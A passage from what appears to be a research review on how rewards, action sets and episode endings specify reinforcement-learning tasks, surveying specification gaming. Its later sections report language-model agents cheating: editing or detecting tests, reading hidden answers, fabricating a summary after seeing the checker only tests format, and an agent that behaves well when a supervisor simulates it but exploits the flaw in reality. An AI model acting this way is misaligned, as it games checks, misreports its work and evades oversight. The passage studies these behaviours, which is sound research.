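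The walking creatures were also Sims's, and here the physics was correct. He rewarded average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some with a somersault that carried them further. Sims presumably knew that tall things fall, but he hadn't foreseen that falling would be an easier way to score than walking. As Lehman and colleagues point out, the only way to find out what many programs will do is to run them, so a person can know every rule of an environment and still not know what the rules allow.

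Some unforeseen consequences are welcome. One team wanted a six-legged robot to have as many gaits as possible in reserve in case it was damaged. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but in simulation the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

### How often does training find such gaps?

These collections don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, 16 of the 26 anecdotes are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. Such accounts are good evidence that something happened and of how it worked. But the collectors were looking for surprises and didn't count the training runs in which nothing odd occurred. Researchers have since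 measured how often such behaviour occurs in some environments for language models.

The bias could run in either direction. An amusing failure is more likely to reach a mailing list than a dull success, but researchers often fix bugs without publishing them, and an exploit that nobody notices is never reported. Some gaps go unnoticed for a long time. In 2018, a team at the University of Freiburg reported that an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert had found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug after decades of play.

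Dharna and colleagues write that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended sandbox, "it will do so". Their anecdotes don't support a claim that strong. In their own NetHack case, several earlier methods had missed the trick with the mould, which suggests that a system may not find an exploit even when one is available.

### Is the fault in the reward or in the environment?

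Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. They expect the first problem will usually require a new reward, and the second a change to the environment.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case of each from the StarCraft II benchmark. In experiments with a more detailed reward, the agents earned points for damaging an enemy's health or shields, and one type of enemy has shields that recharge. The agents learned to wear the shields down, wait for them to recover, and attack again instead of finishing the enemy off. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flawed reward, and running out of the controlled area as a weakness of the environment. As with Osei's rug, though, changing either the reward or the environment could have fixed each problem. Switching off the recharging would have stopped the first behaviour. The researchers stopped the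 second by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues say this case would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for the takeover instead.

Lehman and colleagues list the falling towers as a misspecified fitness function, but Sims kept rewarding speed. He fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before measurement began, which could be described as changing either the starting state or which movement counts towards fitness.

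In another of their cases, the physics and the reward were the same code. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored each arrangement with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at a single point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled that case out. The physicists patched the model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different law, and the collaboration ended.

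Dharna and colleagues conclude that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and environmental constraints "jointly specify a task". The definition of environment misspecification makes the boundary clearer by comparing the actual rules with the rules the designer believed in, but it handles Sims's towers poorly. His beliefs about gravity matched the simulator, so by that definition the environment was fine and the reward was at fault. This assumes the designer has worked out everything that follows from the rules she believes in. Real designers more likely picture a few behaviours, check that the reward ranks those sensibly, and start training. In a case like Sims's, whether people blame the reward or the rules probably depends on which they find easier to change.

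### Would a perfect simulator solve the problem?

Several of these cases look like ordinary software bugs, and Krakovna and colleagues discuss whether such bugs are relevant to agents in the physical world. Their example is a simulated robot from 2019 that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself.

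An abstraction leaves out details on the assumption that they don't matter. Feldt's aircraft simulator, for instance, leaves out the elasticity of the tape that holds the cable. This is harmless as long as the best program in the simulator would also be the best with a real tape. It becomes a problem if the winning program changes the brake pressure abruptly, because the simulator doesn't penalize the oscillations this might cause in a real tape.

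People who build physical systems also rely on simplified assumptions. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system for optimising traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities. A sufficiently clever agent might discover one, and the flaw would be in the real infrastructure. This example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. One can test the argument by asking which of the documented cases would still occur if every simulator matched its target exactly.

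The twitching swimmers, vibrating soft robots and vanishing fireballs would all disappear if each simulation matched the system it models, because they depend on results that system would not produce. The perfect scores for the aircraft brake would also disappear, since a real cable would be under enormous force. The sliding walker probably would too.

The falling towers would remain, because real towers fall. The Q\*bert bug would also remain, because the game doesn't model anything outside itself and a perfect copy has to include the bug. The same is true of the recharging shields in StarCraft II.

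Two experiments on physical circuits support Krakovna and colleagues more directly, because they used no simulator. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of his lab. When he disabled parts not connected to the main circuit, performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle electromagnetic coupling between the parts, which a human designer would not have thought of using.

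Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, but some of the circuits in an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), retold by Dharna and colleagues, did not. Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which usually set the timing. The score rewarded any measurable output, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness over a sample of 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles. Bird and Layzell assumed that a steady signal would have to come from the circuit itself. Some circuits instead used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. One of these received a near-perfect score, although an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly.

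The reward function was partly at fault, since it gave credit for noise and sampled the signal too briefly. But the same reward could not have produced a radio in a room shielded from radio waves. A conventional circuit simulator would also have prevented it, because nobody would have included the computers across the room. A more faithful simulator can therefore add unintended ways to earn reward as well as remove them.

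*The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a robot built for reinforcement learning research, argues that learning directly on the robot avoids simulator exploits because optimisation takes place under the true dynamics. This is right about behaviour that works only in a simulator, but the evolved radio was also a product of true dynamics. Training on hardware ensures that the learned behaviour works on that hardware at the time, but it does not ensure that the designer wants that behaviour.

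Hardware also has rules that designers rarely write down. Most simulations pause while the agent computes its next action. On the Open Ant, the delay between a motor command and the next sensor reading depends on how long the agent takes to decide, and learning performance can vary with the computer that runs the agent. Standard reinforcement learning interfaces, such as Gymnasium, don't specify this timing.

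A mismatch between simulator and world tends to show up when someone tries the learned behaviour outside the simulator. A brake program that relied on overflow would fail its first test on a real runway, perhaps disastrously. But if the mismatch is between the world and what the designer believes about it, such a test may never expose it, because the behaviour keeps working and scoring well. Bird and Layzell found their radio only because they looked at the signal as well as the score.

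## How does the set of available actions grant or withhold permission?

The warehouse robot in the earlier example threw its parcel because throwing was one of its actions and gave the highest return. Training only compares returns, so this robot may in effect use any available action that carries no penalty. The designer therefore permitted throwing by leaving it in the action set, even though nobody had said it was acceptable.

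Comparing scores won't reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose A is a set of actions and A⁺ is the same set with one action added. If nothing else changes, then

max J(π) with A ≤ max J(π) with A⁺,

because the agent can always ignore the extra action. Adding an action therefore never lowers the best possible return under the written reward, whatever the designer thinks of the resulting behaviour. Adding "throw" raised it from −2 to 9.

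Designers often remove actions, but usually to make learning easier. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) reports that researchers who train agents on video games remove controls, mostly by intuition, to avoid "pointless" actions and simplify the software. Its experiments show that removing actions can be crucial for successful learning. One Minecraft environment leaves out "sneak" because it isn't useful. This also prevents the agent from sneaking, though whoever removed the action probably didn't think of it as a prohibition.

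### Too many actions

An action set is too wide if it lets the agent do something the designer never pictured. A single action, such as "throw", can make this possible, and so can a combination of actions that each look harmless. Osei's cleaning robot has only six actions, but a 40-step episode allows 6⁴⁰ sequences of them, or about 10³¹, which is too many for a designer to review.

The list of available actions is sometimes too long to read. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources in a simplified strategy game. Each action specifies a unit, a type of action, and details such as direction and target. On a map of 24 by 24 cells, the paper's formula gives about 3 billion possible actions, most of them meaningless in any given situation. On the smallest map, agents trained with one method learned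 to harvest on the other side of the map as well as their own. They scored about 60 on average, compared with 40 for other successful agents. This is good play in a game, but similar behaviour would be unwelcome in a warehouse robot that took goods from a neighbour's shelves, even though its reward function might look the same.

### Too few actions

An action set is too narrow if it lacks an action the agent needs to behave acceptably, such as stopping, asking for help or declining the task. For example, when stacked pallets block the warehouse robot's route, the robot gets −20 whatever it does and cannot report the problem.

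Suppose the designer adds a "call staff" action that subtracts 5 points and ends the run. If the route is blocked, the robot now does best by calling immediately, for a return of −5. It still delivers when the usual 12-step route is open, because delivery returns −2.

The penalty for calling has to be about right, though. With a penalty of 1, the robot would call staff at the start of every ordinary run, for the same reason that it drove into the ditch. With a penalty of 5, it would also call when the route takes 16 steps, because that delivery returns −6. And if the robot can still throw the parcel for a return of 9, it will do so, and being able to call staff makes no difference. A return-maximising agent has reason to take a way out only when its other options, including exploits, score worse.

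### Writing permissions down with a mask

Designers can also allow an action in some states and forbid it in others, using a technique called action masking. A neural network policy typically gives each action a score l, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ).

A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number before the scores are converted to probabilities. In an example from Huang and Ontañón, four actions each have a score of 1 and so a probability of 25%. Changing one score to −100,000,000 lowers that action's probability to practically zero and raises the others to a third each. A warehouse designer could use a mask to allow throwing only for parcels marked unbreakable.

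An alternative to masking an action is to leave it available and penalise it in the reward. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods for actions that the game's rules don't allow. Agents trained with masking scored 40 on all four map sizes. Penalised agents reached 40 only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was 0.01. They never averaged more than 1 point on the three larger maps, whatever the penalty. A random choice of unit on the largest map is valid only about 0.3% of the time, so the penalised agents rarely earned a reward.

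Penalties may also have side effects in states the agent hasn't visited. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), training without a mask makes an action less likely in states where it is invalid and, because the network shares features across states, also in unvisited states where it is valid.

But an agent trained with a mask doesn't learn to avoid the forbidden action. In the four-action example, choosing an allowed action and receiving a reward changes the scores of all three allowed actions but not the score of the masked one. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, where agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in episodes of at most 200 steps. They note that these agents still did much better than those trained with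 penalties. An invalid action in their game only wastes a turn, whereas in the warehouse, a throw that the mask used to prevent would actually happen.

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (Kwiatkowski, Alvarado and colleagues, 2022) describes masking as a way to restrict the available actions, but states that the reward function "defines the actual task". This division is hard to maintain because a designer can express "don't throw fragile parcels" as either a mask or a reward penalty.

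### When the agent's choice is not what happens

A mask limits what the agent can choose, and a supervisor can also replace the chosen action with another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the MDP to cover such cases. Its modified-action MDP adds P(a | π, s), the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is just the probability that the policy chooses a. The added probability can represent the effect of a mask, a human override or a worn-out motor.

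One experiment tested how agents respond to a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite. The reward for completing the task properly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either place. If the agent is in reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with "abort", which has a reward of −3.

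| Policy | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Learned by an evolutionary algorithm | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

(The averages follow from the rewards above, without discounting.)

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate for the action that actually happened. When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, the −3 counts against aborting, so exploiting still looks like the best action. The evolutionary algorithm scores whole policies by their total return, so an abort counts against any policy that provokes it. In all 100 training runs, it found a policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois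 and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low return, because the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed.

Ignoring modifications is not always desirable, however. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. A designer would presumably want an agent to leave both the switch and the whisky alone, but the Q-learning agent avoided only the switch and the evolved agent avoided only the whisky.

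Langlois and Everitt explain that this is possible if the designer treats the two cases differently. If the training data for the whisky gridworld record the move the agent chose instead of the random move that resulted, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the transition rules and learns to avoid the whisky. So even the choice of which action to log is part of the task specification. The method works only when the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state, so it doesn't work for the supervisor who tests the policy in simulation.

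A designer can't count on an agent to ignore its supervisor because, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes, an agent that ignores what it knows about possible overrides will generally do worse than it could.

Temporarily helping an agent with its actions is risky for a related reason. *Action Shaping* (2026) points out that the guarantee behind potential-based reward shaping does not extend to actions, because adding even a fixed offset to the agent's actions changes which states it visits.

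### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text that other software carries out, such as a command, a file edit or an email. Its action set is whatever its tools, files and accounts allow, but the written task usually mentions only a small part of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) write that task descriptions in natural language "inherently underspecify the action space", meaning that they say what to do without listing everything the agent may or may not do along the way.

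In their benchmark, agents play text games such as Wordle, but they also have eight file commands and a file system where the researchers have hidden the answer. The Wordle prompt doesn't say whether the agent may open other files. Across 12 models, agents read the hidden answer in 12.7% of runs on average. Three models never did, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 56% of runs.

One could object that access isn't permission. Someone who gets the key to a safe in order to fetch a document knows not to take the money, and a language model has read enough human writing to make the same inference. The warehouse robot had nothing except its reward to go on, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but it has some force for language models. Instructions do affect them. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested did it less often, though none stopped completely. An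 explicit rule can therefore narrow the gap between what an agent can do and what people want it to do, but it is less reliable than removing the access. (Roth and colleagues concede that a model may also open a file out of curiosity.)

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what happens when access changes. They altered the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited modifying the tests, but by default the models could edit the test files. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Both are 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

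Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved normal performance and worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. It didn't stop GPT-5 and o3 from using other methods, such as writing code that detects a particular test or returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A designer can't block those methods by removing an action, because they only require writing code, which the task also requires. A rule that separates legitimate code from cheating code is much harder to write than a file permission.

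### Does it help to offer a way out?

*ImpossibleBench* and several other experiments give a model a task it can't complete honestly. If the model also has no acceptable way to give up, that might explain some of the cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested this with leading models from 2025, as part of a larger study with eight settings, including handling customer complaints, sorting email, recording sales, summarising articles, two sets of coding problems and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the sales setting, for example, a model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All the models gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings, Grok 4 most often and the two Claude models least often.

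Raising reasoning effort slightly increased gaming. All six models in this comparison gamed more overall at high effort than at low effort (16,000 tokens of reasoning against 2,480 for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at either level. More reasoning may help a model find actions that nobody mentioned. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, opened the script that would check its work, saw that the script tested only the format, and made up a summary.

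The researchers gave models a way to opt out in the three settings where the task was impossible. In the coding settings, models could enter a command to end the session without submitting a program. In the article setting, the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't do. Averaged over the three settings, gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed the same or rose slightly for the others. The change worked best in the article setting, where rates dropped to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

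They also told models not to use the specific exploit in each of the eight settings, for example not to write code tailored to the tests. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but changed much less in the coding settings. According to the paper, both measures reduce gaming substantially but don't solve the problem, and instructions would probably work less well in real use because designers wouldn't know every exploit in advance.

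The article setting suggests that models sometimes lack an instruction rather than an action. Models could already leave out a summary, and the new sentence only told them that they should. They followed it even though the unchanged checking script would still have given zero to a submission with a summary missing.

*ImpossibleBench* is a better test of a missing action. Zhong and colleagues gave models strict instructions to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, but their setup required a fixed number of turns and returned feedback after each failed submission. When they let models end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

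In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the offer of an exit separately from instructions on when to use it. They put 12 models through 144 simulated scenarios with risky tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. Telling models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit when they lacked information or couldn't rule out harm raised it by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. GPT-5 quit in 0.7% of scenarios with the offer alone and 12% with the explicit rule. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that models have a "compulsion to act" that offering an exit doesn't overcome by itself.

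For some models, then, much of the cheating on impossible tasks depended on having no exit, or not being told clearly that they could use one. This doesn't explain GPT-5's remaining 9%, or the weak response of Claude Opus 4.1, which cheats half the time and so has plenty of room to improve. Training may be part of the explanation. If a model earned reward for passing tests and none for giving up, then going by the warehouse arithmetic, it would learn to ignore the exit whenever cheating earned more reward. But the developers haven't published the training environments, and all three studies offered the exit to finished models, so none of them shows what a model would learn if the exit were available and rewarded from the start of training.

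## How does the rule for ending an episode change what the agent is asked to do?

The warehouse robot's best option was to drive into the ditch, because ending the episode also stopped the step penalties. The rule for ending an episode can have this kind of effect in any task where the agent's actions influence how long the episode lasts.

Suppose an agent gets the same reward c at every step, with a discount factor of γ. If it continues forever, its return is

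c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

If the agent ends the episode now, its return from that point on is 0. With γ at 0.9, continuing forever is worth −10 when the per-step reward c is −1 and +10 when c is +1. The agent therefore does best to end the episode immediately if c is negative and to prolong it as long as possible if c is positive. The designer may have picked the sign of c for another reason, such as to make the robot finish its task quickly.

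### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, the sign of a constant reward makes no difference. Adding k to every reward adds k / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if a policy's episodes last N steps, the constant adds only

k(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ),

and a positive k therefore favours policies with long episodes. This is still harmless if every episode has the same length. The ranking can change once the agent has some control over N.

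Suppose a robot gets a reward of 5 for pressing a button and 0 for waiting, and γ is 0.9. In one version of the task, pressing the button ends the episode. In the other, the episode continues after the press, but the robot can't earn any more reward.

| Task | Reward function | Press the button now | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ends | Original | 5 | 0 |
| Never ends | 1 added to every reward | 15 | 10 |
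| Button ends the episode | Original | 5 | 0 |
| Button ends the episode | 1 added to every reward | 6 | 10 |

In the endless task, the robot collects the extra point at every step whatever it does, so pressing the button is still 5 points better than waiting. If pressing the button ends the episode, it also stops the extra points, so waiting is the better choice whenever the extra reward per step is above about 0.56.

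This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem that potential shaping never changes which policy is best. Giving every state the same potential amounts to adding a constant to every reward, but the theorem then requires adding the same constant in the absorbing state, an extra state that represents the end of the episode. The reward there is zero by convention, and someone who adds a constant to the other rewards usually leaves it at zero.

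Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, show this effect with a simulated two-legged walker whose episodes end when it falls. The walker gets a reward for moving forward, a penalty for effort, and a constant "survival bonus" at every step until it falls. They trained walkers with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested them all without the bonus. A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, clearly worked best. With a bonus of 5, the walker kept its balance but never stepped forward, and with no bonus it tended to fall forward.

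The arithmetic shows which behaviour each bonus favours, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Reda and colleagues describe standing still and falling forward as local minima, behaviours where training gets stuck even though better ones exist. Without the bonus, walking may still have been the best policy but too hard for training to find.

### Survival bias and termination bias

In imitation learning, an algorithm produces the reward from an expert's demonstrations, so a designer can overlook the reward's sign more easily than a survival bonus they wrote themselves.

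Adversarial imitation learning trains two neural networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. The other is the agent's policy, which earns more reward for steps with a higher D. Researchers commonly use one of two formulas for this reward: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive.

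In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that these methods also give zero reward to everything after an episode ends, often unintentionally. The positive formula therefore acts as a survival bonus and the negative one as a penalty on every step, regardless of what the expert did. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the resulting tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

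Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator would compare how often each step occurs in the two sets of data:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of looping agent's steps | D | Reward, −log₁₀(1 − D) |
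|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.48 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent scores higher by looping than by imitating the expert. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for going from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, but in the example it is 63%.

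Jena and colleagues show that the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect R once. Or it can alternate between a wrong action and a right one forever, which returns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

Looping is worth more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618, regardless of how long the expert's route was. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much as finishing.

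They demonstrated termination bias by fixing D at 0.5, so that the reward contained no information about the expert. The negative formula then gives the same penalty at every step, as in the derivation with a constant c. In two simple gridworlds where only reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent still learned to complete the task, so someone who saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that it had learned from the expert.

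The negative formula did worse in gridworlds where an episode can also end in failure. In one, the agent is supposed to open a red door and then a blue door, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. An agent that loses reward at every step has a reason to go straight to the blue door.

One remedy, from Kostrikov and colleagues, is to let the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. If that reward is r, ending the episode is worth an extra γr / (1 − γ) instead of 0, and the agent can learn from the demonstrations whether the expert's episodes end. Computing this value directly from the formula was much less stable in practice than learning it. Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state stands for every kind of ending, so the agent may not learn to tell success from failure. In their tests, the method settled on worse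 policies when failure could end the episode, though they used their own version of it and only three random seeds.

Jena and colleagues instead recommend a reward that can take either sign, log D − log(1 − D). In their model with a perfect discriminator, the agent receives R for the expert's actions and −R for others, so it never gains by looping. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a problem with a reward of this form in an earlier algorithm. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative and the agent often learns to end episodes early. The two findings are compatible because an untrained agent rarely takes the expert actions that would give it positive rewards.

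### A pair of tests

A biased algorithm can look skilful if the best behaviour in a benchmark happens to match its bias. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, adapts the three-state example into a pair of tests. An agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends after 10 steps, or it can end the episode early by moving from one of them to a terminal state, which it can reach in as few as 2 steps.

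In the test called EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should keep the episode going to earn the best return, 10. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so the agent should end the episode as soon as possible, for a return of −2 instead of −10. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes passes only EarlyTerm+, and one that always cuts them short passes only EarlyTerm−.

Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, a widely used adversarial method. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three learned from an expert that behaved optimally in each test.

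They also tested an implementation of a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored endings. In these two tests, every clip of a given length earns the same total, so the comparisons contained no information about the sign of the constant reward, which the method needed to learn, or about anything else. The learned reward therefore kept its random starting values. Some runs matched the expert by luck, while others did no better than random.

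### Endings as part of the objective

In all of these cases, the trouble comes from the special state with its permanent reward of zero. White, whose alternative makes termination part of the objective, does without that state. Every transition gets its own discount, and the return becomes

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …,

where γ₀ is the discount on the first transition, γ₁ on the second, and so on. A discount of 0 is an ordinary ending, while a discount of 0.1 makes a "soft" one, after which a tenth of the later reward still counts.

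White demonstrates this with a taxi on a small grid. The taxi has to fetch a passenger from one platform and take them to another. Each step costs 1 point, except for a successful pick-up or drop-off. Turning costs extra, left turns more than right turns, and the extra cost doubles with a passenger on board. White computed the best policy for three rules about what counts as an ending, with the same streets and rewards each time:

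| Ending rule | What the taxi does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.1 on the pick-up | Makes an extra turn before the pick-up, so that the trip afterwards needs cheaper turns | −7.7 |
| Discount of 0 on the pick-up | Takes the route with the fewest turns to the passenger, then makes costlier turns on the way to the destination | −8 |
| Discount of 0 whenever the taxi is at the pick-up platform with the passenger on board | Picks up the passenger, then drives away from the platform and back again forever | Never delivers |

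When the pick-up has a discount of 0, nothing after it counts, so it doesn't matter which way the taxi is facing when the passenger gets in. With a discount of 0.1, later penalties still count at a tenth of their value, which is enough to make the taxi approach from the better direction.

The third rule looks almost the same as the second, but it ends the episode when the taxi is in a certain situation instead of when a certain event happens. The taxi can re-enter that situation by driving back to the platform. A round trip loses 2.6 points, and the rule doesn't count any losses after that. Driving to the destination would lose more, so the taxi turns back each time. Its actual losses keep growing, because the rule ends the sum without stopping the taxi.

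White says that using the same discount for every transition should in theory produce the same route as the soft ending, but in practice numerical imprecision led to worse policies. With some constant discounts, the taxi never got close enough to pick up the passenger.

White argues for keeping the dynamics and the objective separate, largely for practical reasons. One environment, like the maze in the first section, can support many tasks, but if an ending requires extra states, each task needs its own version of the environment. Programmers also have to write separate code for tasks that end and tasks that don't. In the worst case, the number of extra states is the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 40,000 for a task with 100 states and 4 actions.

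White takes endings out of the dynamics and puts them beside the reward function. This differs from the view that environment dynamics specify behaviour, but the difference is mostly one of classification. The taxi example supports the broader claim that a reward function leaves part of the task unspecified, since the same rewards gave a good route, a worse one and a taxi that never delivers. White classes the transition rules as environment and not as task, but never suggests that the best policy is independent of them. Someone choosing discounts also needs to know the streets, since the third rule would have done little harm if the taxi had no way back to the platform.

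### Endings and time limits

Many benchmark tasks end each episode after a fixed number of steps. The limit may be part of the task, as in a race where the winner is whoever gets furthest in a minute. Or researchers may have added it for convenience, so that the agent restarts often and experiences more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that confusing these two kinds of limit can change what an agent learns.

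Methods such as Q-learning estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the discounted estimate of the next state's value. A true ending has no next state, so these methods use the immediate reward alone. If they treat a timeout as a true ending, their estimates leave out whatever the agent could have earned later.

Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 point, standing still costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most 3 steps from a random starting cell. They trained agents by Q-learning in three ways:

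| How the algorithm treats a timeout | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| As an ending, and the agent can observe the remaining time | Goes to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stands still |
| As an ending, but the agent can't observe the remaining time | Always heads for the nearest goal, even if it can't arrive in time |
| As an interruption, after which later rewards would still have counted | Always heads for the goal worth 50 |

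An agent that can't observe the time experiences timeouts as random endings. According to Pardo and colleagues' formula, its estimated value is 49 when it is one move from the larger goal, about 31 at two moves, 20 at three and 12 at four. The last estimate should be 0, because an episode lasts only three steps, but the agent still heads for the goal and loses reward on each move.

The reward function and the grid are the same in all three cases, so the reward function doesn't determine which agent the designer wanted. The agent that accounts for the remaining time is right if the time limit is part of the task, while the agent that always heads for the larger goal is right if the limit is only used for training.

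An agent can also exploit a time limit that wasn't meant to be part of the task. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point for each later step in the trap. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, so that the episode ends before the agent loses any points. Similarly, a simulated one-legged hopper that had 300 steps and could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

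Pardo and colleagues treated timeouts as interruptions. They assumed that rewards after a timeout still count, and estimated the ones that the agent didn't get to experience. A hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. White instead sets the discount to 0 at the end of an episode, which means that nothing afterwards counts.

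Reda and colleagues found the same benefit with a different learning algorithm. Treating timeouts as interruptions helped most for two of their simulated animals, which reached the time limit more often than the others. They note that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it. The software behind the hopper experiments treated timeouts as endings by default. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports timeouts and endings separately, although a learning algorithm can still treat them the same way.

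Ending an episode can also take the place of a penalty. Pardo and colleagues describe a car stuck in a slow queue, 9 places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5 at each step. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit, so a crash has no penalty except that the car can no longer get there.

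When the agent is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is the better choice because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for staying in the queue. With unlimited time and no discounting, staying in the queue would always work eventually, and overtaking would only add risk. The agent that could observe the time learned to adjust its risks this way. A designer who thinks a crash is just as bad in the last second as in the first would need to add a penalty for crashing.

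### Shortening the horizon on purpose

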